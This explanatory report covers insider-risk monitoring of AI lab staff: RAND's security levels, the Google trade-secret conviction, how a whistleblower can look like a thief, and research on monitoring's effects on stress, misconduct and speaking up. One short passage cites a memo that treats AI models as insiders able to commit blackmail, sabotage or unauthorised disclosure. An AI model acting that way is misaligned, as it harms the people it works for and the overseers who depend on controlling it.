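# Privacy-Preserving Monitoring of AI Lab Staff and Its Effect on Safety Culture

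## Insider risk, staff monitoring and safety reporting at AI labs

Privacy-preserving monitoring of AI lab staff means recording and analysing what employees do on work systems to catch theft, leaks and sabotage, while limiting how much anyone learns about individual employees. AI labs are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that build the most advanced AI models. They hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and many of their staff need those secrets to do their work. The labs also depend on those staff to notice and report dangerous models and decisions. An employee who thinks the company reads every message may keep quiet. Anyone who designs or judges a monitoring programme therefore has to consider how many dangers go unreported because of it, as well as how many thieves it catches.

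Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks, sabotages or carelessly exposes what an organisation protects. Behavioural monitoring means recording and analysing what staff do on work systems to find signs of that risk. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people notice, report and fix dangers. Speaking up means raising a concern with colleagues or managers, or through an internal channel. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a formal internal channel, to an authority or to the public. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful or desired acts because they fear surveillance or punishment.

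Four techniques can reduce what monitoring reveals about people. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that only someone with separately held information can reverse. Masking hides or blurs details in a record, such as message text, file names or exact times. Aggregation reports only totals or averages for groups. Encryption scrambles records so that nobody without the key can read them, and some forms allow calculations on records that stay scrambled. A lab that keeps pseudonymous records also needs a procedure for unmasking, which means revealing, with proper authority, the person behind a pseudonym. Re-identification means working out who a record is about without that procedure, for instance because only one member of a team was travelling that week.

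### Weights, insights and the people who carry them

A lab's most obvious secret is a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A lab knows where its weights are stored, so it can restrict access to them. An earlier report from RAND, a US policy research organisation, recommends that labs keep weights on servers and off laptops, starting at level 2 of a five-level security scale.

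Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples are a new model architecture, a better way to clean training data, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

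Valuable insights are often small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Labs record insights in code, design documents and chat channels, but researchers also carry them in their heads, where server security can't protect them.

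RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up secrets so that few people know all of them. This reduces the number of people worth monitoring, but some monitoring is still needed because someone has to check what passes between compartments, and because a single knowledgeable employee can take an insight out of the lab without touching a file.

Insider risk includes misuse and sabotage as well as theft. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people inside a company could use a powerful internal model for cyberattacks or bioweapons work. Little has been published about sabotage. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a Chinese news report that an intern tampered with code to spoil a model's training, but notes that little information exists about the incident.

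### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, each designed against a particular class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also does everything at levels 1 to 3. The framework describes what a lab would probably need to keep a given insight from a given attacker, but RAND does not tell labs which level to choose.

| Level | Attacker | New measures that bear on staff |
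|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lone amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Threat-detection software on key laptops and servers |
| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, whistleblower reporting and protection |
| 3 | About ten experts with several months and up to $1 million; also insiders | UEBA, DLP, screening of new hires, random spot checks, limits on copying and screenshots |
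| 4 | A leading state hacking group: about 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Insider-risk surveillance, relationship reporting, travel approval, review of publications, searches on leaving secure rooms |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states: about 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work on protected insights, travel restrictions, possibly housing on site |

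Whistleblower protection first appears at level 2, one level before software that monitors individual accounts, but the appendix describing each measure defines it narrowly. Staff must be able to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. A lab could arguably satisfy this with a hotline for reporting suspicious colleagues. The requirement does not clearly cover a researcher who thinks that a model is dangerous or that managers buried a test result.

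Level 3 adds two kinds of software. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for each account or group and flags departures from it. RAND's examples are new routes into a compartment, spikes in data access and odd administrative actions. Each produces a ranked alert for someone to investigate. Data loss prevention (DLP) detects or blocks the movement of sensitive files out of approved systems.

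At level 4, monitoring extends beyond files and accounts. Insider-risk surveillance correlates building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and communications, including both their content and their metadata (who wrote to whom, and when). A security team reviews large deviations. Relationship reporting requires people with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or give someone leverage over them. Level 4 also includes canary traps, which are slightly altered copies of a document that show whose copy leaked. The descriptions of these measures make no exception for messages to a lawyer or documents that an employee gives to a regulator, so a lab would have to write such exceptions itself.

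This evidence is all expert judgement, and none of it measures what happens inside labs. RAND drew on interviews with eight experts and on 20 specialists who contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. They overwhelmingly agreed that insiders, and outsiders who recruit or manipulate staff, are a primary danger, and the consensus was that behavioural monitoring is one of the critical areas for investment. They were divided over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and organisational culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would do some harm, but they disagreed about whether the harm was justified in a particular organisation.

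Four participants had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and one in AI safety. The workshop's three central questions were what counts as an insight, who could steal it and which measures would reduce the risk. Nobody set out to study how monitoring affects people's willingness to report danger. The consensus in favour of monitoring therefore comes mostly from security specialists and concerns preventing theft.

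Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this labs already do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suspect that most leading developers have many of the lower-level measures in place. OpenAI was advertising for an insider-threat investigator by early 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The job required fluency in user behaviour analytics and involved work on data loss prevention controls, so at least one leading lab was already building level-3 monitoring then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some developers that have committed to securing weights against insiders and others that have made no public security commitments.

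### The Google conviction

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice summarised the evidence in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the chips, networking cards and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding an AI company in China. He pitched potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December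 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft counts stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

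So insiders do steal from leading AI developers, and Google is probably not the only victim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts at least two frontier AI companies that have lost research secrets to theft and considers it likely that many similar cases never became public. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government and made better vetting of staff one of their priorities, though it did not reach the ten that participants rated most important. (Several of the paper's contributors, including its lead author, work for a firm that sells security services to AI labs.)

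Ding's conduct also matches what insider-risk teams look for. DLP is meant to catch uploads to a private account. Relationship reporting would have required him to declare his two Chinese companies, which he never disclosed to Google, according to the prosecutors' account in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also alleged that while he was in China promoting one of them, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Comparing entry logs with travel records might have exposed that. It is unclear whether tighter monitoring would have stopped him sooner, and if he did have an intern swipe his badge, he would presumably have lied on a disclosure form too.

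### When a thief and a whistleblower look alike

Ding copied many internal documents, stored them outside the company's control, dealt with outsiders and concealed it. An engineer who believes that her company has hidden a failed safety test may do all of this with a different motive. She opens evaluation reports from other teams' projects to check that she is right, and keeps copies because she expects to lose access once she complains. She calls a lawyer, and later perhaps a regulator or a journalist. Before any of this, she has probably argued with her manager and written something bitter in a chat channel.

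Security specialists treat open discontent as a warning sign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "disgruntled employees" among the attackers that level 3 should stop. They say an adversary might recruit employees who want revenge or "ideological employees serving a cause", a description that would fit many whistleblowers.

Evidence from other industries supports the resemblance. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers, drawn at random from public lists, whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. None worked at an AI lab; intelligence and energy were the most common fields. At least 87% acted for apparently moral reasons. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of these insiders were mid-level staff or executives, who tend to have wide access. At least 90% knew the general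 scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and most of them probably had to read a good deal to learn that much.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. An employee who complains internally, gets nowhere and then starts writing to outsiders will look alarming to an analyst, but this is a common pattern in whistleblowing. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower was heard, so it leaves out people who gave up or settled the matter quietly inside. However, earlier research that did not rely on famous cases found a similar shift towards outsiders.

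Official definitions of insider risk do little to separate malicious staff from well-meaning whistleblowers, because they are based on access and harm rather than motive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) collects the US government's definitions, which cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and concludes that an act can qualify even when the insider thinks it righteous. The memo is about AI models that act as insiders, but the government wrote the definitions with human employees in mind. The memo lists whistleblowing by a model, alongside blackmail and sabotage, as conduct that could amount to an unauthorised disclosure if it involved classified or sensitive information.

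At least one case at an AI lab involved both an internal report of a security concern and an alleged leak. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose job at OpenAI was to help ensure that future AI does no serious harm, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He says the company fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was political. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

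When thieves are rare, even accurate monitoring software can flag far more honest employees than thieves. In a hypothetical lab of 3,000 people with one thief, software that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees would flag about 30 honest people and have a 90% chance of flagging the thief. Employees who have recently been reading outside their own project and writing to strangers would be overrepresented among those 30, and some people do these things because they are preparing a safety report.

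For most of the 30, a false alert leads to an awkward conversation. A close investigation will usually show that the engineer with the safety reports has no investors and no start-up. But the investigator has to identify her to learn her motive, so the company knows who she is before she has reported anything. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation.

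A lab that frightens staff who might report safety problems loses information it has few other ways of getting. Auditors also depend on these staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats a habit of corner-cutting described in staff interviews as a possible sign of wider failures. Staff already have reasons to hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may fear breaching confidentiality agreements if they talk to outside reviewers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that whistleblowers generally have weaker legal protection in private companies, which build most frontier models, than in the public sector.

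### Staff who want tighter security

Many safety-minded employees think their company does too little to protect its secrets. In November 2026, NDTV carried a Reuters investigation of OpenAI, published after the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had complained about security to senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

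They complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three people added that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

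OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also now reviews its internal tools regularly. Two people said the company had recently changed course, and one of them said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

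These employees see security as a safety issue because a stolen model is dangerous in other hands. This is a good reason for monitoring, and staff may resent a programme less if they see it as protection against foreign spies rather than a hunt for leakers. The account is weaker evidence that staff would welcome being watched. The complaints are about who has access to what and who checks the tools, and nobody in the story asks the company to read more messages or follow more people. The five sources were also discussing a company's internal affairs with a journalist, and level-4 surveillance could flag that kind of contact if any of them still works there.

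Narrower access, which the complainants wanted most, would also make monitoring less intrusive. If only the 40 people who need a repository can open it, a lab has to examine the file access of 40 people instead of several thousand, and other engineers can't set off an alert by opening it out of curiosity.

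## What research shows about monitoring, trust and speaking up

Monitoring seems to bother people less when it is less intrusive or when their employer explains it. Both findings come mostly from psychologists who study electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record how people do their jobs, usually so that a manager can judge them. They studied mainly call-centre workers, clerks and students, in other industries and in experiments rather than in AI labs. Few of them measured whether people report dangers. They measured stress, satisfaction, output and petty misconduct, so a lab has to infer from those results how monitoring might affect reporting.

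### More stress, no better work

Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples from monitoring studies, covering 23,461 people, and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took, but they had better attitudes to work where the employer monitored openly and less invasively. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and reached similar conclusions about stress and performance. They also found slightly more misconduct among monitored workers.

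An earlier version of the first project, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), breaks the results down by the purpose and design of the monitoring. It covers 73 samples and 17,512 people. One analysis compares monitored with unmonitored workers, and a separate one compares workers under different kinds of monitoring, such as open and secretive monitoring.

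The table gives the main results comparing monitored and unmonitored workers. The figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Where an interval includes zero, there may be no effect.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
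| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or theft | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | not estimated |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | not estimated | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

These effects are small, except for the one on privacy. If an employer monitored half its workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would put about 54% of the monitored half above the median for stress, compared with 46% of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects still matter when people are monitored for many hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but it assumes the effects accumulate, and half of their studies date from 2009 or earlier.

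The 2020 version reported a small gain of 0.11 in how well people carried out their core tasks, but the gain did not appear in the team's later, larger analysis. Individual field studies have still found gains. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) followed call-centre staff over time and found better call quality when assessments were closer together.

The claim that monitoring increases stress whatever its design also needs some care, because researchers have not measured stress under every design. None of the studies in the 2020 analysis measured it where employers monitored purely to train people. For monitoring meant to keep people and organisations safe, the analysis had four samples, which gave an estimate of 0.16 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.37. The evidence is consistent with all monitoring being stressful, but also with safety monitoring causing no stress.

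An AI lab's insider-risk programme could fall into either of two categories in Ravid and colleagues' scheme. One groups "loss prevention" with performance appraisal, and monitored workers in that category had worse attitudes to their jobs (−0.20). The other covers protecting employees and organisations from harm, where attitudes were very slightly better (0.05). A lab that presents its programme as protection against foreign spies has only weak grounds to expect the second result, since that estimate rests on three samples. Staff may also stop seeing the programme as protection once a colleague loses a job over a leak.

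Results for stress also differ between laboratory and field studies. Siegel and colleagues found no link with monitoring in the laboratory (0.00) and a clear one in the field (0.16). The field figure is probably closer to the truth for a workplace, because employees have more to lose from being watched than undergraduates putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes or folding paper aeroplanes. But most field studies only observe who is monitored and who is stressed, and employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already stressful.

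Hayes, Northup and Richardson (2025), in *Workplace Monitoring*, surveyed nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets for the research arm of ADP, a payroll company. Nearly a third said their employer constantly watched them, and this group reported more stress and lower productivity. Even with such a large sample, the survey can't show that monitoring caused either, because stressed people may be quicker to feel watched.

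### When monitored people break more rules

Security teams will worry more about misconduct than about stress. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey and an experiment. The survey covered more than 100 employees across the United States, some of whom were monitored. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

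A survey like this can't show which came first, because employers with a theft problem have more reason to install monitoring. So the researchers gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. The experiment measured behaviour, and the researchers decided who was told about the surveillance, so a pre-existing theft problem can't explain the result. Their article for managers gives no cheating rates, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was.

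Thiel and colleagues think monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. Monitored participants were more likely to say that responsibility for their behaviour lay with the person in charge of the surveillance. On this account, someone who normally avoids cheating because it is wrong starts to treat honesty as the supervisor's job. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic monitoring increases unethical behavior in gig workers*, propose a related mechanism, moral disengagement, in which people find reasons to exempt themselves from their own standards.

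Siegel and colleagues offer resentment as a simpler explanation. In their account, employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust, feel that the employer has broken an unspoken bargain, and retaliate. Thiel's experiment doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Participants cheated less under monitoring when the administrator treated them respectfully and they received the cash reward they had been promised. Thiel and colleagues say fair treatment protects people's sense of responsibility, but it would also give them less to resent.

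The two explanations suggest different risks for a lab. If monitoring makes employees resentful, the lab should expect more petty misconduct and perhaps more leaks. If monitoring makes them feel less responsible, the lab should also expect them to leave problems to the security team. An engineer who notices a colleague copying evaluation data, or a safety test that nobody ran, may assume that the security team has already seen it. This would reduce reporting even among employees who are not afraid to speak up. Thiel and colleagues did not test this effect, which is a guess based on an experiment about cheating.

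The pooled figure for counterproductive behaviour, 0.09, supports all this less strongly than it appears to. It comes from 11 samples that include Thiel and colleagues' own data, so it does not confirm their result independently. The studies relied on reports of misconduct from employees or their co-workers, and only one took place in a laboratory. The true effects also varied a lot between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.16. If they follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in roughly three settings out of ten.

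Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers. It works when the employer watches for one kind of misconduct and punishes it at once, as with retail staff who know they will lose their jobs if a camera catches them stealing. Uploading model code to a private account is fairly similar, because software can detect that particular act and everyone knows the penalty. Monitoring that gives staff a general sense that the company is watching everything is less similar.

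A lab also wants monitoring to detect misconduct, as well as deter it. None of these researchers studied whether monitoring catches serious offenders, and a lab might accept some extra loafing to catch one person copying its training code. Still, the evidence gives reason to doubt that surveillance makes staff more honest in general.

Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024), in *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust -- and Puts Managers in a Bind*, add that performance fell and deviant behaviour rose when supervisors used monitoring for control. They contrast this with using the data for developmental feedback. Labs can act on this fairly easily by keeping security records out of performance reviews.

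### Trust, explanation and who sees the data

Studies of how monitoring affects trust give mixed results. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, reviewed three decades of research and found nine studies that measured trust. Monitoring reduced trust in five, increased it in three and made no difference in one. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is a poor guide to the average effect, but it does show that monitoring doesn't always reduce trust. In one of the studies, trust held up better when the employer had fully announced the monitoring and supervisors were supportive.

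Of the monitoring features a lab could choose, transparency has the best evidence. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 comparison, workers under more transparent monitoring had better attitudes overall (an effect of 0.24), saw their employer as fairer (0.22), and felt more supported (0.37) and more satisfied (0.38). These effects are larger than the harm that monitoring itself does to satisfaction.

But transparency did not clearly make monitoring feel less invasive. The correlation between transparency and feeling that privacy had been invaded was −0.08, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.03. Only two studies had looked at stress. People seem to think better of an employer who is honest about monitoring them, but they may find the monitoring just as invasive.

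Invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17), a weaker sense of autonomy (−0.22) and lower performance (−0.22). Ravid and colleagues call monitoring more invasive when it covers more of what people do, identifies individuals more precisely, or leaves them less control over it. Giving workers some control over how and when the monitoring happens improved their attitudes by about as much as openness did (0.24). A lab can give staff a say in the rules, as Thiel and colleagues recommend, and then keep to them, although it can't let someone suspected of theft choose when the logging runs.

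Explanations affect behaviour as well as attitudes. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) ran a randomised experiment in an online labour market. They sorted workers into low and high performers, then randomly varied whether they used surveillance and whether they justified that decision by the worker's past productivity. Surveillance made no difference to output on average. Output fell when the researchers did not explain their decision, whether they had used surveillance or removed it.

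A lab that monitors its pre-training team more closely than its policy team should tell both teams why. It can't explain everything, because if a suspect is a thief, telling them what set off an alert also shows them how to avoid the next one. But the experiment involved general decisions about who is monitored, which a lab can usually explain without revealing its detection methods.

There is much less evidence on pseudonymisation, masking and aggregation, the techniques that privacy-preserving monitoring depends on. One relevant scenario study, *Who's watching you?* by Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), examines who can see the data. The researchers told 886 employees about software that monitors work behaviour. According to *Article published* (2025), a summary from the researchers' university, FAU, participants felt that the system invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about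 being evaluated and were less accepting of the system when managers had access to the data.

If people mind monitoring less when their manager can't see the records, pseudonyms should help, since a manager who sees only a code learns little about anyone. But this result is only indirect evidence about labs. Participants imagined a workplace and reported how they thought they would feel. Keeping data from managers is also different from hiding names. A lab could send named records to a security team and keep managers out, or give managers pseudonymous records of a team so small that everyone can guess who is who. Lab staff may also fear the legal department or the chief executive seeing their records, and since either could ask the security team for a name, a pseudonym will reassure only those who believe that such a request would fail.

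Slightly more evidence supports aggregation. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, found worse attitudes when monitoring focused on individuals and when it was unpredictable. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a review for employers, reverses the first finding and presents group-level monitoring as the problem, which contradicts the paper's abstract. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that compared individual with grouped data, too few to analyse separately. It is therefore reasonable to expect that group totals bother people less than individual records, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much less.

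### From feeling watched to keeping quiet

None of the results so far measures speaking up directly, and employees' stress levels and trust in their employer don't determine whether they will report a danger. The nearest workplace evidence concerns organisational citizenship behaviour, psychologists' term for helpful acts that a job doesn't formally require, such as covering for a colleague. Researchers often count raising concerns among these acts.

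Jeske and Santuzzi found less of this behaviour where monitoring targeted individuals and was unpredictable. Insider-risk monitoring usually has both features, since the software looks for unusual individuals and staff don't know what will trigger an alert. The pooled results are less clear. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 analysis, a similar category of voluntary helpful work was no lower among monitored than unmonitored workers (−0.01). It appeared lower under more invasive monitoring (−0.19), but that estimate came from four samples and its interval ran from −0.51 to 0.13. People who stop helping colleagues with everyday work might also still report a falsified safety test.

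Monitoring may also discourage speaking up by reducing psychological safety, the belief that one can take risks with colleagues, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing, without suffering for it. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Outcomes* (2025), a book chapter, draws on existing theories and studies to argue that constant monitoring undermines psychological safety. Ethical Systems cites research on work teams suggesting that surveillance can reduce it and, with it, creativity. In principle, this makes staff more likely to stay silent, but this evidence does not measure what they actually reported.

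Research on government surveillance comes closer to measuring silence, though it concerns states monitoring ordinary internet users. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. Visits fell immediately, and the longer-term trend also changed. The study measured real behaviour by people who didn't know they were being studied. However, Penney could not control who heard about the surveillance, and other news may have affected what people read.

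Penney measured what people read, and people usually read something before they file a safety report. An engineer who suspects a cover-up may never open other teams' evaluation files if she expects the access log to make her look bad. She would then know of nothing to report, so a survey asking whether she felt free to raise concerns would miss the problem.

In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) showed about 250 people a Facebook post about US airstrikes, reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they do online, and then asked how willing they would be to comment. The reminders made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The study measured what people said they would do, and on a political topic, so it is weaker evidence than Penney's of what people actually do.

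Stoycheff's result is still worth taking seriously in a lab, where many safety-minded staff want tighter security. It suggests that employees who approve of monitoring could be the ones it silences most, perhaps because people who accept the watcher's authority also care more about what the watcher thinks of them. A high approval rating for a monitoring programme would then be poor evidence that it doesn't discourage reporting.

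Even modest reluctance to speak up could matter when few people know about a danger. Suppose three employees know that managers buried a test result, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 66%. If monitoring cuts each person's chance to 20%, that falls to 49%. The numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows how a change too small for most surveys to detect could leave many more dangers unreported.

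Compartmentalisation can do more damage than that. If only one employee knows about the result, the chance that it gets reported is 30%, even when nobody is afraid. A lab that compartmentalises its secrets should therefore let some people outside each compartment see that compartment's safety results.

### Would researchers react like call-centre workers?

Lab security software may be less unpleasant for staff than call-centre monitoring, which times every call and shows managers who is slow. If the security software works well, most researchers never receive a message from it. Siegel and colleagues found a much stronger link with stress where the monitoring system gave workers feedback (0.27) than where it did not (−0.02). Job satisfaction fell more where monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25) than where it did not (−0.08).

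All 11 samples on stress without feedback came from laboratory experiments, while three of the four with feedback came from the field. Feedback may make monitoring stressful, or the difference may only reflect the contrast between students folding paper in an experiment and employees worrying about their jobs. The result for targets is based on two samples. An AI lab therefore can't rely on the most encouraging finding for security monitoring.

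Researchers also have more to lose. A slow call costs someone a bonus, while a false alert about model code could end a career or lead to a criminal investigation. Security monitoring can also be far more intrusive. Ravid and colleagues class reading personal email as one of the most invasive forms of monitoring, and they found few studies of any form in that class. RAND's level 4 includes analysing what staff write to one another. The evidence is therefore weakest for the measures that labs facing the most capable attackers would want.

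Researchers may react more strongly to monitoring because they are used to a good deal of freedom. According to Ethical Systems, surveillance may increase counterproductive behaviour more in jobs with more autonomy, and employers who monitor people they have given freedom may lose the benefits of that freedom. But the one study on trust and type of job listed in Kalischko and Riedl's review found that manual workers lost more trust. Both may be true if professionals resent the surveillance but keep trusting their employer.

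Monitoring may also damage the work itself. Ethical Systems reports that surveillance is linked to worse problem-solving and lower creativity. Lower creativity would hurt an AI lab more than a call centre, because the lab's main product is new ideas. The lab might not notice the loss for a long time, since nobody records the experiments that researchers decide not to suggest. Recruitment could suffer as well, and AI labs compete hard for a small number of people who can easily work elsewhere. In one study that Ethical Systems describes, candidates were less likely to accept a job at a company with heavy monitoring, and the usual justifications for it did not improve their view of the company's ethics.

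Researchers at AI labs are also unusually good at avoiding surveillance if they want to. Ethical Systems summarises work by Anteby and Chan on a cycle in which workers try to escape monitoring they dislike, and managers treat the evasion as grounds for more monitoring. In a lab, researchers might start this cycle by moving a frank conversation about a model's test results from the company's chat system to personal phones. Most would only want privacy. But the company would lose an internal record of a safety concern, and the security team would see a group of well-informed employees saying less on official channels, as employees planning a theft would also do.

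The finding that monitoring causes some stress probably applies to AI labs, because it appears in many kinds of work. The benefits of openness and fair treatment probably apply too, because they don't depend on how a workplace measures output. However, the sizes of these effects almost certainly don't carry over. There is no good reason to expect a figure from call centres to hold for several hundred researchers monitored for signs of espionage, so a lab that wants a figure will have to measure the effects on its own staff.

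### Support as an alternative to surveillance

Some insider-risk specialists want fewer employees to turn against their employer in the first place. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insider threats for many years. Its report *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore et al., 2016) distinguishes measures that force employees to act in the organisation's interests from measures that make them want to. It looks at how engaged employees are in their jobs, how connected they feel to colleagues and, above all, how far they believe that the organisation values their work and cares about their well-being (perceived organisational support).

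In an exploratory survey of organisations, Moore and colleagues found less insider misconduct where staff had more of this support. The link may not be causal. Having little misconduct could make an organisation more generous and trusting, or good management could produce both the support and the low misconduct. A supportive organisation might also look less hard for misconduct and so find less. Much stronger evidence would require a lab to change how it treats staff and compare its incidents before and after with those at a similar lab.

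Thiel's experiment gives the idea some causal support. The researchers varied how fairly people were treated, and monitored participants cheated less when the treatment was fair. The cheating was minor and the experiment short, so the result may not extend to stealing model weights. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes related research by economists James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and others, who distinguish employees who cheat whenever they would benefit from those held back by conscience and goodwill towards the employer. Strict monitoring may restrain the first group while eroding the goodwill of the second.

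For a lab, this means support and surveillance suit different people. Linwei Ding was founding a company in China while he copied Google's files, and a kinder manager is unlikely to have stopped him. Support is more likely to help someone whose grievance builds over months after the company has ignored several of her complaints. She is also much more likely to have a safety concern.

Supporting employees can't replace access limits or alerts on bulk copying, because a spy may have no grievance. But unlike surveillance, support has benefits even if it doesn't reduce theft. The lab will still have managers who answer complaints, and an employee with a worrying test result will have someone to take it to before she contacts outsiders.

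## Choosing what to record

Even a lab that treats its staff well has to decide what to record about them. This choice matters more than most later safeguards, because nobody can misuse, leak or subpoena a record the lab never made. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

| What the lab does | What it adds to detection | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits access | Very little, but it prevents many thefts | Who may open what |
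| Logs access to sensitive assets | Snooping outside a person's own work | Projects, working hours, close colleagues |
| Records activity on devices and in buildings | Copying, uploads, visits to unusual places | Daily habits and some private use of a work laptop |
| Reads messages | Plans and leaks that leave no trace in file logs | Opinions, friendships, illnesses, complaints, talks with lawyers |
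| Looks into life outside work | Secret second jobs, debts, pressure from a foreign state | Family, money and travel, including those of people who never worked for the lab |

The order is rough. A lab can probably learn more about someone from ten years of access logs than from a single email, so how long it keeps its records also matters.

### Access limits before monitoring

Access limits can spare employees from suspicion. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, says the company told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email, access she had asked it to remove nearly a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. (OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.)

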